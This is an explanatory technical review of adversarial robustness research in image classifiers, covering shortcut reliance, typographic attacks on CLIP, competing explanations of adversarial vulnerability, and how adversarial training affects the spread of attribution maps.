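Jacobsen and colleagues used pictures of digits to test both sorts of reliance. In one training set, the position of a single added pixel revealed the class. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture. For the test pictures, they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random. The table gives error rates on these pictures, where random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

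| Clue in the training pictures | ResNet, standard loss | Invertible network, standard loss | Invertible network, extra training term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, later removed | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture, later shuffled | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

All these networks had made almost no errors on the training pictures. The extra term, which penalises unused evidence, helped in both cases but didn't solve either. The two rows aren't directly comparable, because removing the pixel only takes evidence away, while a shuffled texture usually points to a wrong class.

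### What current models rely on

Many newer systems build on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and their captions from the internet. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the best match from several text descriptions. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues found that sticking a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP classify the object as whatever was written on the label. *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes this weakness to CLIP's training on text, and proposes a defence that finds the components responsible and suppresses them when the model is in use.

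The weakness extends beyond the original model. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) predicts that larger vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, will inherit it when they use CLIP's image encoder. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites SCAM, a test of 99 vision-language models in which written words lowered accuracy by 26% on average. The paper also reports that attackers can now use a language model to plan where in a scene the words will look natural.

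Like an adversarial patch, a written word causes CLIP to misclassify an image partly by adding false evidence, so the attack doesn't show that CLIP ignores the object when there is no word. Relying on text is also reasonable, since the word "milk" on a bottle is usually good evidence of what is in it.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) looked more systematically for reliance on the wrong evidence. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of several CLIP models into internal features, then estimated how much each feature contributed to a given answer. They flagged features that contributed far more than usual when a model confidently matched a picture to the wrong class. They found more than 220 failures. Some involved words in the picture or misleading visual cues, and others came from the labels, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Larger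 models did better but still had these problems.

They also studied a skin cancer classifier built on a version of CLIP. One of its most influential internal features represented a red hue, which made the classifier less likely to predict melanoma. When they reddened the pictures, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other marks rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. A hue can cover the whole picture, so here too the classifier relied on a kind of evidence rather than on a few pixels. The reliance was much less extreme than in the artificial data, since the classifier still identified most of the reddened melanomas correctly. Retraining it with random variation added along the direction of that feature reduced the loss of accuracy to about 5 points.

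Current models seem to have better evidence available. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people examined 6,600 internal features from three vision transformers. Early layers mostly represented colours, lines and other local details, while later ones represented parts of objects and whole objects. One feature responded to the foreheads of many different animals. However, a network can represent a forehead without giving it much weight in the final answer.

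### When narrow reliance is a fault, and what it leaves unexplained

A classifier is often right to base its decision on a small part of an image. If a bird takes up 5% of a photograph, a good classifier should concentrate on that 5%, and one that also used the sky would be relying on a shortcut. A classifier should use more of the image only if the additional pixels contain evidence about the object. A fair test therefore has to compare what the classifier uses with what is available, as with the digits that could be identified from the numbers the classifier ignored.

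Whether a shortcut is a fault also depends on where the classifier is used. In photographs collected from the internet, bamboo is evidence of a panda, and using it improves accuracy. Relying on bamboo becomes a problem when a panda is in a zoo without any, or when someone adds bamboo to a picture of something else.

The more serious objection is that narrow reliance doesn't by itself explain why invisible changes work. Classifier B, which uses ten pixels, withstands the dense attack that defeats classifier A, which uses all 10,000. Shah and colleagues' argument doesn't answer this objection, because it depends on measuring the perturbation by its ℓ2 size. In the example with 25 measurements, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget needs to move each measurement by 1 whether the classifier uses one or all 25. Jacobsen and colleagues didn't test whether their extra training term made small perturbations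 less effective, so their results don't settle the matter either.

This view can explain an invisible attack only if small changes to many pixels can reverse the few patterns the classifier uses, as the fragile-pattern view holds. The classifier's reliance on so few patterns could then explain why the rest of the picture, which still shows a dog, doesn't correct the mistake.

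## Which explanation of oversensitivity do the tests favour?

The geometric, fragile-pattern and interference views can all be partly true. A network could learn a fragile pattern, store it in a direction that overlaps with others, and take in so many pixels that an attacker can reverse the pattern without visibly changing the image. But the views make different predictions. In the table, the geometric view covers both boundary tilting and the argument that many tiny changes add up.

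| | Geometric view | Fragile-pattern view | Interference view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do perturbations carry information about the target class? | not necessarily | yes | only indirectly |
| Should more training data help? | somewhat, by reducing errors and overfitting | no, the patterns still predict the class | no, overlap can still be the best solution |
| Should a wider network help? | no | no | yes, if it stores no more features |
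| Where should attacks transfer? | between networks with similar gradients | between networks that learn the same patterns | between networks that arrange their features alike |
| What does adversarial training remove? | steep responses in directions where images barely vary | fragile patterns | overlap between features |

Transfer is a poor test because two networks that learn the same patterns probably also have similar gradients and may arrange their features in similar ways. The question about class information distinguishes the explanations better, and researchers have tested it most.

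### What a new network can learn from attacked images

The main evidence is the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on attacked, relabelled images. In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on their work. The overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the relabelling results with their own code.

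Two of the comments offered other explanations for these results. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the attacks had added a little robust evidence for the new label by taking ten patterns from a robust linear classifier and training a linear model on those patterns alone. When the wrong labels were random, this model got 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right, against 10% for guessing. Robust evidence therefore explains at least part of the success with random labels, and a deep network might extract more of it. When the wrong label was always the next class, the model got only 6.8% right, which suggests that robust evidence doesn't explain that result.

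Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, used it to label the training images, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly. Wallace argues that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that training on the relabelled attacks works the same way.

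A network's natural mistakes often reflect real patterns in the images. It might call a horse on grass a "frog" because many frogs appear against green backgrounds, and a new network trained on that wrong label can still learn the association. When every dog is labelled "frog" whatever its background, anything useful the new network learns about frogs has to come from the perturbation.

### Perturbations that teach nothing about the target class

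An ordinary targeted attack may add real evidence for its target. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" by making the picture slightly bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fool one network f but leave ten others unaffected. The ten had the same design and training images as f, but started from different random weights. The attack minimises

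$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

Here x′ is the altered image, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, y is the correct label, and f₁ to f₁₀ are the other networks. The left term pushes f towards predicting "plane", and the right term keeps the other networks predicting "dog".

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels, using both ordinary PGD and the new attack. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

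| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Newly trained network gives the target label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the attacked images: correct label on ordinary images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the attacked images: shifted label on ordinary images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to call dogs "frog", as a person would if taught from the same images. The results were similar with an ℓ2 budget. The comparison also weakens Wallace's explanation, because nearly all the labels in both sets match the attacked network's predictions, but the new network learned much about the true classes only from the PGD images.

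Nakkiran's result shows that some perturbations exploit quirks of a single network. It can't show that all of them do, because Nakkiran searched for such quirks on purpose, and ordinary PGD with the same budget found perturbations from which a new network could learn something. A single PGD perturbation may also contain both useful patterns and quirks. But attacks that aren't specially built to exploit quirks can still do so. Crawford and colleagues found that, at a budget of 1/255, most successful attacks on one network hardly affected others of the same design.

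Also, Nakkiran's perturbations may contain useful patterns. The term that keeps the ten other networks classifying the image as "dog" may add fragile evidence for "dog", which would mask any evidence for "frog" when a new network trains on the perturbed images. The experiment therefore shows only that, on balance, the perturbations don't help a new network learn the target class.

Nakkiran also built a problem whose data seem to contain no fragile patterns. Each image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), apart from random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ attacks of up to 0.9. But Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one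 pass through the data was robust. Overfitting caused the weakness here, which fits the geometric view better than the other two.

### The reply from Ilyas's team

In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that adversarial examples can come from overfitting and other faults in a model. But they claim that standard attacks often reverse patterns that help with classification, so fixing a model's faults would not be enough to make it robust. They say they never meant to claim that fragile patterns are the only cause of adversarial examples, or that the dataset alone is responsible.

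Ilyas et al. also think Nakkiran's result supports the link they had found between how well attacks transfer to other models and how well models learn from attacked images. Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer, and models trained on images with those perturbations don't learn to classify ordinary images.

This reply is reasonable, but its claim is weaker than the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests. It also doesn't include an estimate of how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from fragile patterns.

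The relabelling experiment is harder to explain with the interference view. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network can learn from attacked images because the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features. But if an attack makes a network classify an image as "cat" by changing features unrelated to cats, a new network trained on such images should learn that those features mean "cat", which wouldn't help it recognise real cats. Their explanation could still work if features overlap mainly with related ones. Stevinson and colleagues found that similar classes, such as cat and dog, lie closer together, but nobody has shown that this is enough to explain the result.

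### Are the fragile patterns useful for anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, agree that fragile patterns help a classifier trained with labels, but doubt that they are real evidence about what is in the picture. Much as Ilyas and colleagues had done, they rebuilt one set of training images with a standard network and another with an adversarially trained one. They then trained new networks on these images in four ways: using labels, matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts, and removing noise.

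To measure what each network had learned, the researchers trained a linear classifier on its internal activations. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same training method achieved with ordinary images, so a score of 1 means no accuracy was lost. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.79 for images rebuilt with the robust network and 0.31 for those rebuilt with the standard one. Attacks computed on a network trained one way also rarely fooled networks trained another way.

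Li and colleagues conclude that fragile patterns are shortcuts that work for one kind of training. This narrows the fragile-pattern view but doesn't refute it. The standard network used to rebuild the images was a classifier trained with labels, so the rebuilt images kept the patterns useful for that task. A network trained to fill in hidden parts may rely on different fragile patterns, which those images would lack. The weak transfer fits this explanation, but it also fits the interference view, since a different training task could change how a network arranges its features.

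They also found that networks trained without labels, using the images rebuilt with the robust network, had little robustness under AutoAttack. A network's robustness therefore can't depend only on its training images.

### What adversarial training removes

In work published in August 2026, Elimadi combines the fragile-pattern and interference views. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they interfere less. If so, the reduced interference results from dropping the fragile features and may not be what makes the network robust.

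In most experiments, nobody knows beforehand which features are fragile. Elimadi therefore created a synthetic dataset with 100 features and chose in advance which would be robust and which fragile. The 30 robust features had their values multiplied by 6, and the 70 fragile ones by 0.2. The small models had the same design as Gorton and Lewis's, with 20 dimensions for the 100 features. Elimadi trained some in the standard way and others adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of a tenth of the average input's length, and compared them in four settings, where each feature was active in 10%, 12%, 20% or 22% of examples.

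In all four settings, the adversarially trained model dropped the 70 features marked as fragile and no others. In the two settings where features were rarest, the standard model dropped none.

The experiment's design makes this very clean result likely. When features are active 10% of the time, a typical example has about three active robust features, each with a value of about 5.7. This makes the input's length nearly 10 and the attacker's budget nearly 1. A fragile feature never has a value above 0.2, so the attacker can easily erase or fake one. Elimadi notes that the models can be sensitive to the ratio between the two sizes. The four settings also come from a range in which adversarial training was already known to drop more features than standard training.

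The last step in the chain is true almost by definition, because Elimadi measures superposition as the number of features stored per dimension, which falls whenever a model drops a feature. Like the other small models, these have no classes for a fragile feature to predict. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding weak features, but not that this happens in an image classifier or that the reduction makes a classifier harder to fool.

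Results from real networks don't always fit the chain. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes increased the effective number of features. Those networks may have replaced fragile features with a larger number of robust ones, but a count of features can't show whether this happened.

Stevinson and colleagues also disagree that a feature is fragile before any network has learned it. They argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class. They tested part of this in their small classifier by forcing one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. This is good evidence that overlaps determine which inputs an attacker changes, but it doesn't show how much harder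 the network would be to fool without overlaps.

### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would vary superposition throughout a full-size network while keeping its training data and clean accuracy the same. If robust accuracy rose substantially as superposition fell, interference would be a major cause of vulnerability. If it hardly changed, fragile patterns or the geometry of the images would be the better explanation.

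Widening the network may not make its features less crowded, because a wider network may store more of them. Stevinson and colleagues think this happens as models grow. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduces superposition. However, dropout may also change which patterns a network learns, in which case nobody could tell which change had affected its oversensitivity.

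Stevinson and colleagues came close to running the missing experiment with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. They widened the layer just before the class scores from 20 to 100 dimensions, which reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.16 to 0.05, while clean accuracy stayed at about 83%. But they changed only that layer, and they didn't report robust accuracy for these networks. In their CIFAR-10 transformers, widening the same layer barely improved robust accuracy.

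A smaller, easier test would measure superposition in a network trained on the images that Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt using a robust network. It would show whether removing fragile patterns is enough to reduce superposition, as Elimadi's chain implies.

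## Does training against tiny changes concentrate reliance on few pixels?

Adversarial training is the standard defence against dense attacks, but it may make a network depend on a small number of pixels, because a network that learns to ignore faint evidence has less evidence left to use. Theory predicts this for linear classifiers. In deep networks, adversarial training makes attribution maps more uneven, but whether this does any harm depends a lot on the images and the test.

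### How a weak pixel loses its weight

Adversarial training of a linear classifier keeps the sum of the absolute weights small relative to the margin, which favours classifiers like B, with its ten large weights, over classifiers like A, with its 10,000 small ones. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out what this does to each weight during training. With labels y of +1 and −1, one training step on an attacked image changes the weight w of pixel i by

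$$\Delta w_i = g'\cdot\big(y\,x_i-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\big)$$

Here g′ is how steep the loss is at the attacked image, and the formula leaves out the step size. The y·x term moves the weight towards agreement with the label, while the ε term always moves it towards zero.

Which term is larger depends on the pixel's strength, the average of y·x over all pictures. This assumes pixel values are scaled so that the averages for the two classes are equally far above and below zero. Chalasani and colleagues prove that if a group of pixels is independent of the others once we know the class, its weights shrink on average whenever the group's strength is below ε. They shrink faster the further the strength is below ε.

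With a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, a pixel with a strength of 0.10 can keep a large weight, while one with a strength of 0.01 loses its weight. If every picture were like the one in the two-classifier example, each of A's pixels would have a strength of 0.025, which is below the budget. Adversarial training would then shrink all 10,000 of A's weights, even though together they classify the picture correctly. B's ten pixels would keep their weights because each has a strength of 0.5.

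An ordinary penalty on the sum of the absolute weights has a similar effect, but it pushes the weights toward zero throughout training. In adversarial training, g′ multiplies both terms, so this push fades once the classifier gets the attacked images right by a wide margin.

The proof covers the average effect of a single step, not where training ends up. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, 2023) shows that training may never settle, even for a linear classifier, if it alternates between finding the best attack and refitting the classifier to the attacked data. This could happen when an attack pushes a weak pixel past zero. The pixel then points to the wrong class, so refitting reverses its weight. The best attack then pushes the pixel the other way, and the cycle repeats. A robust solution exists in Balcan's setting, but this kind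 of training may not find it.

Some researchers use sparsity itself as a defence. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, first reduce each picture to a short list of numbers, each computed from only a few pixels, and then classify the list. A linear classifier's answer is safe up to an ℓ∞ budget equal to the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights on the pixels. This budget is 0.025 for A and 0.5 for B.

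They also tried a small nonlinear network on handwritten digits and on photographs of aeroplanes and frogs. It lost accuracy more slowly under attack than the same kind of network given inputs that each depended on all the pixels. But they measured attacks by ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size, so we can't tell from these results how accurate the network would be under a change like the six-pixel one that defeats B.

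### One strong clue and many weak ones

In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described a simple problem in which a classifier has to choose between one strong clue and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 values:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

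The strong clue x₀ gives the right answer with probability p₀. Each of the other values is a weak clue that is almost pure noise, with an average slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other. The constant α sets how informative the weak clues are when combined.

Let p₀ be 0.95, d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. The sum of the weak clues then averages 300 for the class +1 and −300 for the class −1, with a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that adds them up is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong clue. But an attacker who lowers every weak clue by 0.06 changes the average for the class +1 from 300 to −300.

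The situation reverses if we limit the attacker by ℓ1 size, the sum of the absolute values of all the changes. The attacker can then put the whole change into a few values, so the attack is closer to a sparse one. A total change of 2 is enough to turn the strong clue from +1 to −1, but it lowers the sum of the weak clues only from 300 to 298.

| Accuracy | Strong clue only | Sum of the weak clues |
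|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95% | 99.9% |
| Every value moved by up to 0.06 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Total change of up to 2 | 0% | 99.9% |

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that every classifier faces this conflict. Every classifier's error rate, averaged over these two attacks, is at least 50%, so none does better than one that always gives the same answer.

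The two attacks can make the classes look identical. The ℓ∞ attack can make the weak clues of an input from class +1 point to −1, and the ℓ1 attack can reverse the strong clue of an input from class −1. In both cases, the strong clue then usually points to +1 and the weak clues point to −1. Since nothing distinguishes the two inputs, a classifier that gets one right must get the other wrong.

Tramèr and Boneh found nearly the same conflict between ℓ∞ attacks and small shifts of the picture. If an attacker can shift a picture by up to three pixels in each direction, the strong clue can end up in any of 49 places, and it is hard to distinguish from the weak clues around it. A classifier can avoid this by ignoring all 49 places, but then it has only the weak clues left, and an ℓ∞ attack defeats it.

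Photographs are much more complicated than this, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that the same limit applies to them. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 and ℓ1 attacks of 2000/255, the latter being about the same total change as turning eight values from black to white. Networks trained against several kinds of attack usually made 5 to 10% more errors than networks trained against just one, so there was a conflict, but it was far from total, as it was in the artificial problem.

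Handwritten digits were harder. A network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks seemed to resist all three, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that don't use gradients, because training had partly led it to mask its gradients.

These experiments show that it is hard to resist both kinds of attack at once, but not that adversarial training leaves a network more vulnerable to sparse attacks than standard training does. Also, the strong clue in a photograph could be a pattern that covers many pixels, such as the outline of an animal, rather than a single pixel. A network that relied on such a pattern might have a fairly even attribution map.

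### Measuring how uneven a map is

To find out what happens in real networks, researchers compute the Gini coefficient of the attribution map, also called its Gini value. Economists use the same measure for inequality of income. Sort the sizes φ of the n attributions from smallest to largest. Then

$$\text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_i (2i-n-1)\,\phi_i}{n\sum_i \phi_i}$$

Suppose a picture has four pixels. The sum in the numerator multiplies their attributions, from smallest to largest, by −3, −1, 1 and 3. If the attributions are equal, these products cancel and the Gini value is 0. If one pixel has all the attribution, the value is 3/4 = 0.75. Shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 give 0.45. The highest possible value is 1 − 1/n, which is almost 1 for a real picture. Doubling every attribution leaves the Gini value unchanged, so it measures how the attribution is spread but not how strongly the network responds.

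Chalasani and colleagues used this measure because they considered uneven maps a benefit. A bank that turns down a loan application has to explain why, and a decision based on three facts is easier to explain than one based on 300. Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training with standard training plus a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. The table shows how much each raised the average Gini value of maps made with integrated gradients.

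| Data | Classifier | Rise after adversarial training | Rise with the weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Small pictures of clothing | convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | deep network | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Descriptions of mushrooms | linear | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Emails (spam or not) | linear | 0.17 | 0.15 |

For the linear classifiers, adversarial training and the weight penalty gave nearly the same result, as the theory predicts. In the deep networks, the weight penalty did little, but adversarial training made the maps more uneven. So the unevenness in deep networks probably doesn't come from having many weights close to zero. Adversarial training directly penalizes a large sum of absolute gradients on each image.

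An uneven attribution map gives a shorter explanation, but whether the classifier is also better depends on what the network stopped using. Ignoring the background of a dog photo improves the classifier, while ignoring most of the dog discards relevant evidence.

### More errors on larger photographs

Duan and colleagues reported that a few input features dominate the predictions of networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and that this effect grows with the training budget. They suspected that such networks would be less reliable than standard ones when something disturbs those features, and designed the inductive noise and occlusion attacks to test this.

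Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in $L_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, repeated the tests with ResNet-18 networks trained against PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They made the maps from the gradient at each pixel. They also summed each map within square blocks and computed a second Gini value from the block totals. If every block had one bright pixel and nothing else, the Gini value for pixels would be high, but the one for blocks would be zero.

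| | ImageNet-100, standard | ImageNet-100, adversarial | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.3% | 70.7% | 77.6% | 57.6% |
| Gini value, pixels | 0.544 | 0.933 | 0.530 | 0.666 |
| Gini value, blocks | 0.328 | 0.565 | 0.342 | 0.527 |
| Sum of absolute gradients, relative to standard | 100% | 1.9% | 100% | 2.4% |
| Errors under black squares | 17.6% | 32.3% | 56.2% | 40.5% |
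| Errors under grey squares | 8.3% | 10.9% | 36.1% | 18.0% |
| Errors under white squares | 13.7% | 40.8% | 52.2% | 40.9% |

(The error rates must count only pictures that the network got right before the attack, because 8.3% is lower than the standard network's error rate on ordinary pictures.)

On ImageNet-100, the Gini value rose from 0.544 to 0.933. If some pixels shared the attribution equally and the rest had none, a value of 0.544 would mean that 45.6% of the pixels shared it, and 0.933 would mean that 6.7% did. In a 224 by 224 picture, 6.7% is about 3,400 pixels, so "few pixels" here can still mean thousands, far more than classifier B's ten.

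The sum of the gradients fell to about 2% of its value in the standard network, which makes the result harder to interpret. Even if those 6.7% of the pixels held all the remaining gradient, their average gradient would be less than a third of the standard network's average. Adversarial training therefore made the network less responsive at almost every pixel, with a much larger reduction at most pixels than at a few.

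Chen and colleagues attribute the extra errors to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence. On pictures it classifies correctly, its average confidence is 77%, compared with 97% for the standard network. Disturbing the top pixels changes the adversarially trained network's scores less, but its margin is also smaller, so a smaller change can alter the answer.

White squares raised the error rate on ImageNet-100 from 13.7% to 40.8%, while grey squares raised it only from 8.3% to 10.9%. Grey squares add the least false evidence, so their small effect is only weak support for the idea that the network needs the covered pixels. Much of the harm from white squares seems to come from what they add rather than from the pixels they cover.

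The result was clearer when Chen and colleagues used noise. With inductive noise on the top pixels, the adversarially trained network was wrong about 70% of the time on ImageNet-100, more often than the standard network. But it also did worse than the standard network when the noise was on random pixels. So at least some of its errors come from strong noise anywhere in the image, not only from damage to the pixels it relies on most.

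### Why uneven gradients make noise worse

Chen and colleagues give a simple argument for why unevenness should matter. If we add independent noise with standard deviation σ to some pixels, a linear score typically moves by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where the sum runs over the noisy pixels. For a given sum of absolute weights, this is smallest when all the weights are equal. Suppose the absolute weights add up to 1 and σ is 0.2. If 10,000 pixels share the weight equally, noise on all of them typically moves the score by 0.002. If ten pixels share it, the score typically moves by about 0.063, roughly thirty times as much, because there are fewer random changes to cancel one another.

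This comparison assumes that both classifiers have the same margin. But when we scale the weights of A and B to add up to the same total, A's margin is only a twentieth of B's. Spreading the weight therefore helps much less in their case, although A is still slightly more robust to noise.

Replacing pixels instead of adding to them brings in another effect. If the replacement has mean μ_δ and standard deviation σ_δ, and the original pixels have mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x, the average squared change in the score is

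$$(\mu_\delta-\mu_x)^2\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)^2+(\sigma_\delta^2+\sigma_x^2)\sum_i w_i^2$$

A single-colour square has no variation, so σ_δ is zero. If the square is grey, its brightness is also close to the picture's average, so the left part nearly disappears. If it is white, the left part can be large, especially when the weights under the square have the same sign and their effects add up. This would explain why white squares do so much more damage than grey ones.

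### Spreading the reliance out again

Chen and colleagues also tried to train a network that resists dense attacks without becoming so uneven. Their method, input gradient distillation, starts with a standard network and keeps its weights fixed. It then trains a second network adversarially and rewards it for having gradients that point in a similar direction to those of the standard network:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,f(x')\big)-\lambda\,\cos\big(\nabla_x f^{y}(x),\;\nabla_x f_{\text{std}}^{y}(x)\big)$$

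CE is the cross-entropy loss on the attacked image x′. The second part compares the new and standard networks' gradients of the correct class's score on the original image x, and λ sets the weight of this comparison. The cosine depends only on the gradients' direction, so the new network can copy how the standard network spreads its gradient over the picture while keeping its own gradients small. Small gradients protect it from dense attacks.

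The table shows the results on ImageNet-100, where λ = 0 is ordinary adversarial training.

| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gini value, pixels | Errors, black squares | Errors, grey squares | Errors, white squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.7% | 33.3% | 0.933 | 32.3% | 10.9% | 40.8% |
| 1 | 71.4% | 33.0% | 0.834 | 31.5% | 10.2% | 38.3% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 32.3% | 0.737 | 22.7% | 6.0% | 28.5% |
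| 4 | 72.2% | 31.2% | 0.694 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 24.2% |

Under inductive noise, the error rate fell from about 70% to about 10%, and the network did better than the standard one when λ was above 1. Robust accuracy fell by one to two points, while clean accuracy rose slightly.

This is the best evidence that the unevenness does harm. The networks with aligned gradients had about the same confidence as the ordinary adversarially trained one, and the sum of their gradients was still about 2% of the standard network's. The main change was in how the gradient was spread. The comparison is imperfect because copying a more accurate network's gradients may also teach the new network something about the classes.

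The result also shows that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can rely on pixels more evenly without losing much resistance to dense attacks.

The remedy works less well for squares than for noise. With λ = 1, the Gini value fell by about 0.1, but the error rates barely changed. Chen and colleagues think this is because the important pixels still cluster in a few regions, such as a bird's wings, where one square can cover many of them. The Gini value for blocks supports this explanation, since it fell only from 0.565 to 0.532 even with λ = 4.

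Duan and colleagues had tried a simpler remedy called CutOut, which hides part of each training picture. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100, CutOut reduced errors under black squares from 32.3% to 21.2%, but under white squares only from 40.8% to 39.9%. The Gini value stayed at 0.924. On CIFAR-100, errors fell from 40.5% to 12.6% under black squares and hardly at all under the other colours. The networks had apparently learned to cope with black squares without learning to use more of the picture.

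### Where the pattern breaks down

On CIFAR-100, adversarial training raised the Gini value too, but the adversarially trained network made fewer errors than the standard one under squares of every colour and under inductive noise. Chen and colleagues accept that a higher Gini value doesn't necessarily make a network more vulnerable to these attacks.

They suggest that unevenness matters more in pictures with more pixels. The Gini value also rose much less on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet-100, which may explain part of the difference. To test their suggestion, they used TinyImageNet, whose pictures are 64 pixels wide, twice as wide as those in CIFAR-100. Aligning the gradients reduced errors under inductive noise more clearly on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-100. This fits their suggestion, but the two datasets differ in more than picture size.

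The strength of the noise also matters. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures degraded in various ways, at five levels of severity. Its noise is weaker than the noise in the attacks. The table gives error rates for Gaussian noise on the same 100 classes.

| Severity | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with aligned gradients (λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 66.3% | 38.2% | 23.6% |
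| 5 | 96.5% | 92.0% | 82.7% |

Here the adversarially trained network does better than the standard one at every level, although its gradients are far more uneven. It does worse only under the stronger noise of the attacks. The adversarially trained network is therefore the better choice for a camera with a slightly noisy sensor, provided its lower accuracy on clean pictures is acceptable.

Chen and colleagues say the order changes because weaker noise reduces the influence of the weights, but that can't fully explain it. In a linear model, halving the noise halves its effect on both networks, so whichever network is more reliable on a given picture stays more reliable. The reversal must come from something the linear model leaves out, such as how the gradients change once the noise has moved the picture far from the original.

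### How far to trust the maps

A Gini value describes the map, which may not describe the network very well. Gradient maps of standard networks usually contain a lot of speckle, which spreads the attribution over the whole picture. If the gradients were drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution, the Gini value of their sizes would be about 0.41, not far below the standard network's 0.544. The standard network's map may therefore look even because it is noisy, not because the network makes good use of half the picture.

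Chen and colleagues at least partly answered this objection by also computing the Gini values with four other methods, including integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of a picture to remove speckle. Adversarial training produced more uneven maps with these methods too.

Sparseness and faithfulness are separate properties of a map. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) measures faithfulness by removing inputs and checking whether the prediction changes most for those with the highest attribution. A map that marked one arbitrary pixel would have the highest possible Gini value even if the decision didn't depend on that pixel. Eigen-CAM builds its map from the main direction of variation in a network's internal activations, without using the class score, so a tightly focused map doesn't necessarily mean that the decision depended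 on the highlighted area.

Caicedo and colleagues also warn that no single measure is fair to every kind of map. Some methods highlight broad regions, and deleting single pixels is a poor test of those, so the team deletes whole regions instead. For the same reason, comparing the Gini values of two networks makes sense only when the maps come from the same method.

Because gradient alignment trains the gradients directly, a network might learn to have an even gradient on ordinary pictures while still relying on the same few pixels. An attack that uses the gradient map would then damage the wrong pixels, and the network would seem more reliable than it is. The results on ImageNet-C count against this, because networks with aligned gradients still made fewer errors under noise that covers the whole picture and doesn't depend on any map.

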